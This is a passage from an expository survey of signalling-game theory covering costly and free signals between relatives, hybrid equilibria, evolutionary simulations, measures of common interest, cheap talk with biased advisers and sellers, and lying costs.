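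Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, liken this cycle to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both have an equilibrium in which each side mixes its strategies. In the signalling case, called a *hybrid equilibrium*, needy signallers always signal, some healthy ones lie, and donors respond to only some signals. Two conditions determine how often healthy signallers lie and how often donors respond.

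Donors must do equally well by giving and by keeping, since otherwise they would all do the same thing. Let p be the share of signals that come from needy signallers. Giving costs d and brings k times the average need of those who signal, so

k(pn + (1 − p)h) = d, which gives p = (d/k − h)/(n − h)

In the example p is 0.4/0.7, or four sevenths. Needy animals are 40 per cent of the population and all of them signal, so another 30 per cent must be signalling while healthy. Since 60 per cent are healthy, half the healthy animals signal need falsely.

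Healthy signallers must also do equally well by lying and by staying silent. If donors respond to a share q of signals, a lie brings h − kd with probability q and always costs c, so

q(h − kd) = c, which gives q = c/(h − kd)

Here q is 0.02/0.05, so donors answer 40 per cent of signals. A needy signaller strictly prefers to signal, because it gains 0.75 when a donor responds, or 0.28 per signal on average after subtracting the signal's cost.

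The signal's cost deters lying in the honest equilibrium, but it has no effect on the proportion of liars here because it appears only in the second condition. As the cost c falls towards zero, half the healthy signallers go on lying, but the donors' response rate falls to zero. The mutual information between states and signals stays at 0.28 bits out of a possible 0.97, while that between states and acts is only 0.03 bits at c = 0.02 and vanishes as the signal becomes free. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's choice to measure information in acts therefore matters here.

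Needy signallers get all the benefit. Donors do equally well whether they respond to signals or ignore them, so these signals do not quite meet Searcy and Nowicki's standard for being honest on average, which requires that the receiver gain by paying attention. Because donors also bear half of what their relatives lose by signalling, they are about 0.007 worse off than in the equilibrium without signals.

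The hybrid equilibrium exists only if an uninformed donor would keep the resource. If 95 per cent of signallers were needy, donors would keep giving even if every healthy signaller lied, so nothing would limit the lying.

### When need comes in degrees

Real hunger varies by degrees, and the more levels of need there are, the smaller a lie can be. Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen published a continuous version of the game in 1992. The signaller's need, u, can take any value from 0 to 1, and so can the donor's loss from giving, v. All values are equally likely, and neither party can see the other's. The signaller can send signals of any strength, and stronger signals reduce its fitness more.

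A donor that knew u would give whenever v was less than ku. If signals reveal u exactly, a signaller that slightly exaggerates its need wins over the donors whose loss is just above ku. Each of these donors brings it a gain of u, less k times a loss of ku, or (1 − k²)u in all. Every small increase in claimed need brings in k times as many extra donors. To deter exaggeration, the cost of a signal must therefore rise with need at the rate k(1 − k²)u, and adding up from zero gives

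c(u) = k(1 − k²)u²/2

The average signaller gives up k(1 − k²)/6 of its chance of survival. For parent and offspring, where k is one half, this is 0.06, and the neediest signaller gives up 0.19. The loss disappears only at k = 1, so free signals cannot reveal every degree of need between animals with any conflict of interest.

Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this equilibrium with one they call guesswork, in which nobody signals. The donor assumes an average need of one half and gives if v is less than k/2. Relative to a donor that never gives, the two arrangements change payoffs as follows:

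| | Costly honest signals | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller's gain | k/6 | k/4 − k³/8 |
| Donor's gain | k⁴/6 | k²/8 |

The signaller does worse with signals than without them whenever k is below √(2/3), about 0.816, and the donor does worse whenever k is below √(3/4), about 0.866. Below 0.816, both would be better off if signalling did not exist. This range includes parents and offspring, full siblings, and the sisters in an ant colony, whose relatedness is usually three quarters. Guessing works well because donors that would lose little already give, and those that would lose a lot already keep the resource. A signal changes only the decisions in between, but every needy signaller loses some fitness by sending it.

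The figure of 0.816 depends on all needs and all losses being equally likely. The required cost depends only on how donors' losses are distributed, while the value of the information also depends on how needs are distributed. Signals would benefit a population more if its donors' guesses were often badly wrong. *Costly Signalling*, Lachmann's explanation of the work for general readers, leaves open whether signalling in nature is worthwhile for those involved.

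### Free signals that group degrees of need

These calculations assume that signallers with different needs always send different signals. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, drop that assumption and find many more equilibria. Signallers within a range of need can send the same signal, and the donor then responds to their average need. Lachmann and Bergstrom prove that, with suitable signal costs, any division of the scale of need into groups can be an equilibrium, as long as each group covers an unbroken range. The neediest and the healthiest can therefore share a signal only if those in between use it too.

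Pooling, in which animals with different needs send the same signal, can reduce what signallers must give up to stay honest when some types are rare. In one example, desperate signallers lose 0.7 without the resource and needy ones lose 0.4, while donors lose 0.3 or 0.1 by giving it. If relatedness, k, is one half, desperate signallers must give up 0.125 to distinguish themselves, and needy ones give up nothing. If one healthy signaller that would lose only 0.1 without the resource joins them, revealing everyone's state requires needy signallers to give up 0.025 and desperate ones 0.15. If the healthy animal instead sends the same free signal as the needy, the original amounts still suffice, and donors lose almost nothing by occasionally feeding it.

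In the continuous game, the right grouping needs no cost at all. Suppose there are two free signals, "needy" and "fine", and let t be the need at which a signaller is indifferent between them. Donors respond to "needy" as if the need were (1 + t)/2, the average for that group, and to "fine" as if it were t/2. The donors that give only in response to "needy" have losses between kt/2 and k(1 + t)/2, and their average loss is k(1 + 2t)/4. The signaller at the boundary is indifferent if its own need equals k times that average loss:

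t = k²(1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = k²/(4 − 2k²)

At k = 0.5 the boundary is at a need of 0.07, so only the healthiest 7 per cent of signallers say "fine" and the rest say "needy". The healthiest say "fine" because a signaller that needs almost nothing does better to leave the resource to a relative that might die without it.

The table shows how this depends on relatedness. The third column measures information as in the uniform-quadratic game. The last two columns give the signaller's and the donor's changes in payoff, respectively, compared with guesswork.

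| Relatedness k | Signallers who say "fine" | Variance removed by two free signals | Two free signals | Costly signals that reveal every need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 5% | +0.0010, +0.0001 | −0.0189, −0.0072 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 20% | +0.0073, +0.0021 | −0.0260, −0.0208 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 47% | +0.0212, +0.0111 | −0.0098, −0.0176 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | +0.0313, +0.0313 | +0.0417, +0.0417 |

Both parties do better with free signals than with guesswork at every relatedness in the table, though the gain is tiny at k = 0.25. Lachmann and Bergstrom find that at k = 0.5, the free way of dividing signallers into two groups benefits signallers more than any other two-group division. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, show that free honest signals are possible under very general conditions in this game. They connect the result to evidence that begging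 uses little of a nestling's energy, which had led some researchers to doubt that theories of costly signalling apply to begging.

Allowing more than two free signals barely helps, for a reason similar to the one in Sobel and Crawford's game. A signaller with need u would like the donor to act as if the need were u/k², or four times the true need when k = 0.5. This bias grows with need and disappears at zero, so signallers can be divided into any number of groups. However, at k = 0.5 each boundary between groups must be about 14 times as high as the one below it. With three signals the boundaries are at 0.005 and 0.07, and the third signal only separates the almost perfectly healthy from the nearly healthy. Using more than two signals therefore still removes only about 20 per cent of the variance, because more than nine tenths of signallers send the same one.

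A pooled signal may need a cost even when there is no conflict. Suppose k = 1 and only signallers with a need below 0.1 are supposed to say "fine". Donors then treat the others as having an average need of 0.55. A signaller with a need of 0.2 and its donor would both do better if the signaller said "fine" and was treated as having a need of 0.05, which is closer to the truth. "Fine" would therefore have to carry a cost to keep the boundary at 0.1. Lachmann and Bergstrom suggest that this could happen between cells of one body if the only two signals available had fixed physiological costs.

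Transmission errors can lower the signal cost needed for honesty. With k = 0.5 and a boundary in the middle of the scale, signalling need must cost 0.09 if donors always perceive the signal correctly, but only 0.06 if they mistake it for the other one a tenth of the time. Errors make lying less beneficial because donors may misperceive the lie and, knowing that errors occur, respond less strongly to the signal they perceive.

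Brilot and Johnstone (2002), in *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*, show that free signals carry relatively little information, particularly between distant relatives, which agrees with the low figures at k = 0.25. They also find that competition among several signallers can make each of them less inclined to display. In *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* (2003), they suggest that free signals are more likely to be stable early in chicks' growth, when parents can meet the brood's demands and chicks are more often full. They expect informative free signals to disappear as the chicks grow older. The free equilibrium above requires some signallers to want so little that they decline the resource, and a nest where every chick is still hungry has no such signallers.

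*On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals* argues that pooled equilibria depend on obstacles that keep signals from varying in form, and that such obstacles will be uncommon in nature. Begging, for instance, can vary in loudness, posture and duration.

Full honesty also does not necessarily have the cost that Johnstone and Grafen calculated, because their formula assumes that a signal of a given strength costs every signaller the same. In *One problem, too many solutions*, Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) let the cost also depend on the signaller's condition and find infinitely many honest equilibria. In some of these, the cost is negative for certain signallers. The 0.816 threshold therefore applies to one way of enforcing honesty and does not show that all detailed signals between relatives are wasteful.

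### Which outcome evolves

The same animals may therefore have a costly honest equilibrium, an equilibrium without signals and, if a less costly signal is available, a hybrid one. A population already at an equilibrium will tend to stay there. Huttegger and Zollman (2013) argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that relying on equilibrium analysis can mislead biologists about evolution, because it does not show that a population is likely to reach the equilibrium.

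Simulations can estimate this. Kane and Zollman use the two-population replicator dynamics, in which signallers and donors evolve separately and each strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average in its own population. If xᵢ is the share of signallers that follow strategy i, it changes at the rate

xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff of signallers)

and donors follow the same rule. Signallers can signal always, never, only when needy or only when healthy. Donors can give always, never, only after a signal or only after silence. The set of starting mixtures from which a population reaches an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*, and a larger basin makes the equilibrium a likelier result.

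A 2010 paper by Huttegger and Zollman had applied this method to the two-state game for particular payoffs. According to Kane and Zollman, the paper found that costly honesty and the equilibria without signals are both stable, and that for some payoffs evolution more often leads to no signalling. It also found that a hybrid equilibrium could evolve from a relatively large range of starting points, and that it evolved more often than costly honesty did for a corresponding set of payoffs.

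Kane and Zollman tested whether these findings depended on the payoffs. They drew 1,000 random games in which costly honesty is an equilibrium despite a conflict of interest, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest signalling. Honesty evolved more often when the signal cost little more than the minimum needed to sustain it. They then drew 1,000 games in which the signal cost too little to keep signalling fully honest. Populations reached the hybrid equilibrium in these games far more often than they had reached costly honesty in the first set. Hybrid outcomes were most common when the signal's cost was low but not close to zero. Near zero, the hybrid equilibrium lies very close to one in which donors never respond, and populations seldom settle on the hybrid.

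That comparison involves different games, so Kane and Zollman also gave signallers a choice between two signals in the same game. One had a cost above h − kd, enough to support full honesty, and the other had a lower cost. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, the hybrid equilibrium with the less costly signal had a larger basin of attraction than the honest equilibrium with the costlier one. The honest equilibrium was more likely only when the costlier signal had a very low cost and the other was nearly free.

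These results are good evidence that costly honesty is hard to reach under this model of evolution, but they do not show how common hybrid signalling is in nature. Kane and Zollman drew each payoff and k evenly between 0 and 1, subject to the conditions for the equilibria, whereas relatedness in real families is not evenly distributed. The model also has no mutation or random drift and only two levels of need. Huttegger and Zollman later found that mutation makes hybrid equilibria more important in a similar game. Kane and Zollman say it is unknown whether anything comparable exists when need varies continuously. They add that field data from a hybrid equilibrium might look like honest signalling with noise, unless researchers test for variation in who lies and in which donors respond.

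In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) replaced evolution with learning. They paired two software agents that used Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the payoff from each action, updates its estimates as it plays and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The signaller could stay silent, send a weak signal costing 0.25 or send a strong one costing 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and each setting was repeated 1,000 times. Silence was the signaller's most common strategy in every setting. The researchers conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, and that donors usually learn either to give without a signal or to keep the resource.

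However, the design could not have produced honest signalling. Each signaller was needy in every round of a run or in none, so there was no variation in need for a signal to convey. The agents also chose their actions based on what both had done in the previous round, so a signaller's strategy could not depend on its current need.

The payoffs would have prevented it too. In all three settings n was 1, and the other values and results follow. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent learned that strategy, under the learning settings that worked best.

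| k | h | d | Donor's best action if it knew the need | Signaller always silent | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Keep, in both states | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Give, in both states | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Give, in both states | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

An honest equilibrium requires d/k to lie between h and n, so that the donor wants to treat needy and healthy signallers differently. The ratio is 1.6 in the first setting, which is above n, and about 0.13 and 0.06 in the other two, which are both below h. In all three, a donor that knew the signaller's state would act the same way whether the signaller was needy or healthy, so even a free and perfectly honest signal would be useless to it.

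Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue more generally for silence, on the grounds that signalling always lowers the signaller's payoff if the donor's action stays the same. This is true, but the purpose of a signal is to change the donor's action. Maynard Smith's conditions predict the agents' silence for these payoffs, so it does not count against his honest equilibrium. A fair test would let need vary from round to round, let the signaller respond to its own need and the donor to the current signal, and use payoffs such as n = 1, h = 0.2, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5. The weak signal would then be harmful enough to deter healthy signallers but not needy ones.

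## Can signals inform when interests are opposed, and is the size of the conflict the right measure?

Sobel and Crawford varied the bias within a single game, and relatedness can vary in the same way within Maynard Smith's game. But two different games can differ in what the parties disagree about as well as in how much they disagree. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated thousands of random games to test whether the amount of conflict still predicts honesty across games.

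### A sample of random games

Each game has three equally likely states, three free signals and three actions. A computer picked 18 payoffs from the whole numbers 0 to 99, one per party for each combination of state and action. The researchers sorted the games by common interest, C, which depends on how many pairs of actions the sender and receiver rank the same way. C can take ten values in these games, and they collected 1,500 games at each. They searched every game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions carry some information about the state. Their search can miss equilibria, so their counts of games with such an equilibrium may be too low.

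The share of games with an informative equilibrium rises steadily with C, from a tiny minority at C = 0 to most games at C = 1. In about one in nine games with full common interest, the same action is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for information and the share stays below 100 per cent. The amount of information conveyed is harder to predict from C. Some games with very low C have equilibria that convey a lot, and some with high C have equilibria that convey as little as 0.03 bits.

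### Information despite reversed rankings

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple game that has an informative equilibrium even though the two rankings are reversed in every state, making C = 0. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Action 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Action 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

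The sender uses two messages. It sends the first in state 1, the second in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 2. The receiver takes action 1 after the first message. After the second, it takes action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 3 with probability 1/3.

After the first message, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. The receiver does better with action 1, which averages 4.67, than with action 3, which gives it 6 in state 1 but nothing in state 2, an average of 4. After the second message, state 3 is twice as likely as state 2 and all three actions average 2, so the receiver is willing to randomize. The sender also has no reason to switch messages. In state 1 the first message gives it 5 and the second an average of 4, while in states 2 and 3 both messages give it an average of 2.

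The sender pools state 2 with each of the other states, which makes it risky for the receiver to exploit what it learns. The receiver randomises its actions so that the second message doesn't become too attractive to the sender in state 1. Either message reduces the receiver's uncertainty from 1.585 bits to 0.918, so it conveys 0.67 of a possible 1.585 bits.

Neither party gains from this information. Action 1 is one of the receiver's best replies to each message, so the receiver could ignore the signals, take action 1 every time and still average 3.33, its equilibrium payoff. The sender would average 3 either way. The signals therefore do not meet Searcy and Nowicki's standard for honesty on average.

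In state 1, both parties also consider action 1 nearly as good as their favourite, an agreement that C leaves out. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez refined the measure by also checking whether the parties agree about which actions are better than average in each state. They found a second game that has no common interest even in this stricter sense, and it also has an informative equilibrium. In this game, both parties gain slightly from the signals. The receiver averages 5.05 instead of 5, and the sender 3.48 instead of at most 3.33.

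### How much the best action depends on the state

Common interest compares the two parties' rankings of the actions within each state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also measured how much each party's own ranking changes from state to state, which they call contingency of payoff, K. K is 0 if a party ranks the actions the same way in every state and 1 if its rankings differ as much as possible.

A receiver with a low K can do well by always taking the same action, so it seldom needs the sender's signal. When the sender's K is low, informative equilibria are more common at intermediate levels of C than at somewhat higher ones. A sender that wants the same action in every state can agree completely with the receiver only if the receiver also wants that action in every state, and then there is nothing to communicate. At intermediate levels of C, the receiver does want to match its action to the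 state, and the two can sometimes reach a compromise.

### Which outcomes evolve

In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) repeated the study with the replicator dynamics that Kane and Zollman used, to find out how often communication evolves in such games. They again took 1,500 random games at each level of C, ran each from 1,000 random starting mixtures of strategies, and measured the information in the receivers' actions after 1,000 units of time.

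The share of runs that ended with communication rose smoothly with C. This share had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in the earlier study. Common interest therefore predicts how likely communication is in a random game, even without the assumption that the parties start at equilibrium.

At C = 0, communication persisted in about 10,000 runs, at most 2 per cent of the total. None of these runs was approaching an equilibrium, and most had entered a cycle. In one game, the information rose and fell between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Senders in that game always used a certain message in state 3, sometimes in state 2 and never in state 1, so the message reliably ruled out state 1. When few senders used it in state 2, it was strong evidence of state 3, and receivers switched to the action that suited them in state 3. That action was very good for senders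 in state 2, so more of them began sending the message. Receivers then switched back, and the cycle began again.

These cycles are fragile. With a small rate of random mutation, communication never lasted at C = 0. In the original sample, the lowest value of C at which any population moved towards an informative equilibrium was 0.22.

### When one party's gain is exactly the other's loss

A sender and receiver can rank the actions in opposite orders without their interests being completely opposed. Interests are completely opposed in a *constant-sum game*, where the two payoffs in a given state add up to the same total whatever the receiver does. All such games have C = 0, but the game in the table is not constant-sum, because its payoffs in state 1 add up to 10 for action 1 and 6 for each of the other two actions.

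In a constant-sum game, messages give the receiver no useful information in any equilibrium. Let v be the receiver's average payoff from always taking the best single action. By the argument Wolitzky gives for zero-sum games, the receiver's average payoff in every equilibrium is exactly v. After any message, the receiver's best reply is at least as good as that single action. If it were strictly better after even one message, the receiver would average more than v. The single action is therefore a best reply to every message, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them all.

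Elliott Wagner showed in 2012 that evolving populations may never reach such an equilibrium. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe how senders and receivers with completely opposed interests can follow a chaotic path that never settles. Whenever signals become informative, receivers exploit them. This gives senders a reason to change their code, which receivers must then learn. The amount of information the signals carry varies during this process.

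*Matching pennies* has the same kind of instability. According to *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, in many learning processes in zero-sum games, only the average over time approaches equilibrium. The paper compares calling this convergence to saying that the moon converges to the earth because the earth is at the centre of its orbit. A biologist who pooled many years of signals from such a population could therefore find little information in them, even though the signals were informative in any given season.

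Shea and colleagues distinguish informational content from functional content. A signal has informational content if it changes the probabilities of the states, and functional content only if the match between states and actions helps keep the signalling system stable. Signals in Wagner's populations have only informational content, because no stable system exists.

Small populations can also communicate away from equilibrium when the conflict is milder. Huttegger and colleagues give an example much like the hiring game in which Sally always wants the demanding job. The sender gets 1 from the high action in either state, but the low action gives her 0 in the high state and 0.8 in the low state. The receiver wants to match the action to the state, which is high 40 per cent of the time. The only equilibria are uninformative, yet in the limit of very rare mutations a small population spends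 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly and 19 per cent at equilibrium.

Senders' average payoff is 0.48 without communication, 0.88 with honest signals and 1 if they lie to receivers who believe them. They gain 0.40 by moving from no communication to honesty but only 0.12 by moving from honesty to lying, so chance mutations lead a population into honesty more easily than out of it. This effect fades as the population grows. C does not reflect the effect because it weights each state by its probability, so it is 0.4 here however little a low-state sender gains from lying.

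### The same amount of agreement with different results

Two games can also have the same C but different equilibria. Suppose a buyer needs either product A or product B, with equal probability. The right product is worth 1 to the buyer, the wrong one −2 and no purchase 0, so the buyer purchases a product only if at least two thirds sure that it is the right one. The seller knows which product the buyer needs and earns the same from selling either.

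The seller wants a sale in every state, just as Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Yet honest advice is an equilibrium and conveys the full 1 bit. An uninformed buyer would buy nothing, but either recommendation leads to a sale, so the seller has no reason to lie.

Suppose the seller earns 10 per cent more from A. If the buyer always trusted the seller, the seller would always recommend A. In the most informative equilibrium, the seller recommends A whenever it suits the buyer and half the time when it does not. After hearing "A", the buyer is exactly two thirds sure that A is suitable and accepts ten times out of eleven, which makes both recommendations equally profitable for the seller. As in hybrid equilibria, the seller sometimes lies and the buyer sometimes refuses, each limiting the other. The information conveyed falls to 0.31 bits, and it would fall just as far if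 A earned only 1 per cent more. A larger margin would only make the buyer refuse more often.

The seller ranks A above B and B above no sale. Across the two states, the seller and buyer rank three of the six pairs of actions the same way, so C is 0.5. If the seller lost money on each sale of B, it would rank A first, no sale second and B last. The seller and buyer would then agree on all three pairs when A suits the buyer and on none when B does, so C would still be 0.5. But the seller would always gain by making the buyer more confident that A suits, so its signals could not convey any information.

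*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) proves a general version of this contrast. When there are two states and the sender ranks the actions the same way in both, communication can be informative for some starting beliefs if and only if the receiver's ranking differs from the sender's in each state. If their rankings agree in even one state, communication with such a sender can't be informative, whatever the starting beliefs.

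They argue that how each party's payoffs change from one state to the other matters more. Suppose one message leads to action a in state 1 and another leads to action a′ in state 0. For both messages to be honest, the sender's preference for a over a′ must be at least as strong in state 1 as in state 0. The receiver will choose a when it thinks state 1 is more likely only if its own preference shifts in the same direction. If the two parties' preferences shift in opposite directions, no information can pass, even if they rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

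In 2020, Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid worked out how well a sender can do when its payoff depends only on the receiver's action. Such a sender, like a Sally who always wants the demanding job, must do equally well from every message it uses. As Lyu and Suen explain, a receiver that is indifferent between two actions can choose randomly between them, with probabilities that make the messages equally good for the sender, as the buyer does after hearing "A".

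### Comparing two goods

For the same reason, a seller who always wants higher valuations cannot say anything credible about a single good. The economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed that a seller with two goods can make some credible claims.

Let the qualities of the goods, θ₁ and θ₂, be independent, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The seller wants the sum of the buyer's two estimates to be as high as possible. Without information each estimate is 1/2. If the seller says truthfully that the first good is better, the estimates become

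E(θ₁ | θ₁ > θ₂) = 2/3 and E(θ₂ | θ₁ > θ₂) = 1/3

The buyer's estimates of the two goods still sum to 1, whichever good the seller names. The seller cannot gain by lying, because praise for one good lowers the buyer's estimate of the other by the same amount. The buyer's expected squared error on each good falls by one third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

The seller can give more detail by stating the exact difference in quality, d. The estimates then become (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, which again add up to 1, and the error on each good falls to 1/24. With n similar goods, the seller can credibly rank them all, which removes a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the initial variance. For nine goods that is 80 per cent, close to what an adviser with a bias of 0.04 can convey about a single number.

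The seller can report truthfully even if one good matters more to it than the other. The possible pairs of qualities form a square, and a line through its centre divides them into two sides, with one message for each. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the sides, so if the seller preferred the first message at the start, it must prefer the second at the end. At some angle in between, it is indifferent and can report truthfully. If the seller earns twice as much from the first good, for example, one message at that angle gives estimates of 0.61 and 0.28, and the other gives 0.39 and 0.72. Counting the first good double, both add up to 1.5.

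This honesty depends on the buyer knowing exactly how the seller weighs the goods. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium of this kind survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure of the sender's preferences. A seller would praise whichever good privately earned them a penny more, whatever its quality, so the buyer would learn about the seller's margins instead of the goods' qualities.

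A seller's payoff may also depend slightly on the state, perhaps because disappointed buyers return goods. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that, in games with two states, not all equilibria survive small changes of this sort.

An adviser with the same bias on two numbers has a strict incentive to report the difference between them honestly. Suppose the receiver chooses two actions to match θ₁ and θ₂, both parties have squared losses, and the adviser wants each action to be b higher than the receiver does. The adviser cannot credibly raise both actions, but both parties want the same difference between them, so misreporting it would lower the adviser's payoff. A bias of 0.25 prevents all communication about one number, but with two numbers and the same bias on each, the adviser can remove half the variance however large b is.

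When an adviser reports the difference between two qualities, only the gap between its two biases matters. An adviser who wants the actions to be 0.9 and 0.8 too high has a bias of 0.1 when comparing the two qualities. Once the gap exceeds one half, a simple comparison no longer works, but the parties can divide the square of possible values along a different line. If both qualities are uniformly distributed, then for every size and direction of bias, some division into two messages is informative. An adviser biased only about the first quality, for example, can be fully honest about the second.

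### Biases that change direction

Even when the state is a single number, a large bias need not prevent communication if the bias is zero at some state. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls a bias *outward* if the sender wants a higher action than the receiver in the highest state and a lower one in the lowest state. An *inward* bias is the reverse, such as that of a cautious adviser who wants every action closer to the middle.

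Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sender wants θ + β(θ − 1/2), where a positive β means an outward bias. The two parties agree at θ = 1/2 and disagree more the further θ is from 1/2. The average size of the bias is β/4.

With β = 1 the average bias is 0.25, which would rule out all communication if the bias were constant. Because it varies with the state, the sender can still say truthfully whether the state is above or below 1/2. The receiver responds with 0.75 or 0.25, and a sender at the midpoint is indifferent between the two. This two-message equilibrium exists for any positive β and removes 75 per cent of the variance. Four intervals, with boundaries at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, remove 85 per cent. Gordon shows that games with an outward bias have equilibria with every number of intervals, because the parties can keep adding distinctions near the point where they agree.

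An inward bias of the same size can have the opposite effect. Take an average bias of 0.2 in each direction, so that β is 0.8 or −0.8. Both games have an equilibrium with a boundary at 1/2. Suppose the boundary starts slightly too high, at 0.51, and the parties take turns adjusting to each other. With the outward bias and two messages, the boundary moves back towards 0.50, but with the inward bias it moves to 0.525, 0.56, 0.66 and 0.89, after which every sender uses the same message. Cautious advisers' preferred actions all lie close to the middle, so a small shift in the receiver's responses changes which message many of them prefer. Gordon's stability test therefore selects babbling in this inward game, while in the outward game a small extra interval near the middle would grow.

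### What the degree of conflict predicts

C is a good guide to whether communication is possible in a game with randomly chosen payoffs, but real conflicts are not a random sample. Sellers and job applicants often want the same action in every state, and for such senders more agreement can make communication less likely. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez suggest that comparing preferences within each state and then averaging may be the wrong way to measure conflict, and the example of the two sellers with a C of 0.5 supports this suggestion.

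The relation between the size of the conflict and the amount of communication is exact only when the games differ in a single parameter, such as the size of a constant bias in the uniform-quadratic game. Across different kinds of conflict, a larger average bias can go with more communication. An outward bias averaging 0.25 leaves the receiver better informed than a constant bias of 0.12, under which signalling removes at most 58 per cent of the variance.

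## How far do lying costs, checks and a second sender raise the conflict that honesty can survive?

In the uniform-quadratic game, a constant bias of 0.25 ends all communication when Sally can lie without penalty, Rayco cannot check what she says or ask anyone else, and the two never meet again. Changing any one of these conditions can let more information reach Rayco.

### When exaggeration has a cost

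In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) gives Sally a cost of misreporting. If her ability is θ and she claims m, she loses λ(m − θ)², where λ is the intensity of the cost. The cost could come from random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

Suppose b and λ are both 0.25. If Rayco places Sally correctly, a slightly higher level is worth 2b to her per unit. If her claim already exceeds the truth by m − θ, raising it further costs her 2λ(m − θ) per unit. For claims to reveal ability exactly, the two must balance, so claims have to rise with ability at the rate

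b / (λ(m − θ))

Someone of ability 0 claims 0, someone of ability 0.10 claims 0.48, and someone of ability 0.20 claims 0.71. Rayco knows this pattern and infers the true ability from the claim. Sally would like to avoid the cost of exaggerating, but if she claimed 0.20, Rayco would conclude that her ability was 0.02.

Claims rise so steeply with ability that everyone above about 0.275 claims to be at the top of the scale, and Rayco gives them all a level of 0.64. Rayco can therefore infer any ability below about 0.275 exactly but cannot tell higher ones apart. This equilibrium removes 62 per cent of the variance at a bias where cheap talk removes none.

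Information disappears completely only if everyone claims the top. The least able Sally then gets level 0.50 and pays λ for the lie, a total loss of (0.5 − b)² + λ. Admitting her ability would get her level 0 at no cost, a loss of b². She prefers the lie only if

b ≥ λ + 1/4

so a lying cost of λ raises the limit from 1/4 to 1/4 + λ. It also changes the case for delegation. Without lying costs, Rayco does better to hand over the decision whenever cheap talk conveys anything. Kartik finds numerically that once λ reaches 1/4, communication is better than plain delegation at every bias. Other equilibria may exist, but only those in which low states separate and high states pool pass a test that restricts what Rayco may infer from unexpected claims.

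In that model the truth is the least costly report, and both parties understand it in the same way. But an analyst may have to justify a price target with a private valuation model. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who bear a cost for departing from such a private reference point, called an anchor. Even a very small cost can then support an equilibrium close to full revelation. As the cost falls, senders exaggerate more, until differences between their anchors hardly affect what the receiver infers. Their total expected cost does not fall to zero, and they can end up worse off than under babbling.

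Bertomeu also considers a sender who gives a free label, such as "buy", together with an anchored number. At moderate misalignment, the combination does better than either part alone. At low misalignment, all parties prefer the label alone because free labels already divide the states finely. Adding the number shifts the boundaries between labels, which loses more information than the number adds.

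### The liar's cost and the honest sender's cost

In Kartik's equilibrium, exaggeration is costly for nearly everyone, including senders whose ability Rayco infers correctly. Zahavi thought such costs were unavoidable. He and Avishag Zahavi wrote in 1997 that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Penn and Számadó document that he applied this principle to human language, art and even signals between cells of one body.

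Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give a simple counterexample to the claim that honest signals must be costly. Suppose an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost, but signalling a higher quality kills it. Every animal then signals its true quality, although each would gain if receivers overrated it.

The Sir Philip Sidney game shows the same thing with less drastic penalties. With k = 0.5, h = 0.2 and d = 0.3, a healthy chick gains 0.05 by lying if begging is free. If begging costs a healthy chick 0.06 and a needy one nothing, only needy chicks beg, and they do so at no cost. If it costs a needy chick 0.5 and a healthy one nothing, needy chicks still beg, but so do healthy ones. A cost to honest signallers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

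Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove this for a broad class of games. Let B(z) be a signaller's benefit from receiving an amount z, and let T(z) be the effect on its fitness of the signal that obtains z. If the two effects add, honesty requires B + T to peak at ẑ, the amount that a fully informed receiver would give:

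T′(ẑ) = −B′(ẑ) and T″(ẑ) < −B″(ẑ)

These conditions determine how T changes around ẑ but not its value at ẑ, which is the cost of honest signalling. That cost can be positive, zero or negative. If it is negative, the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. When survival and reproduction are multiplied instead of added, the terms depend on one another, but honest signals with zero or negative cost still exist.

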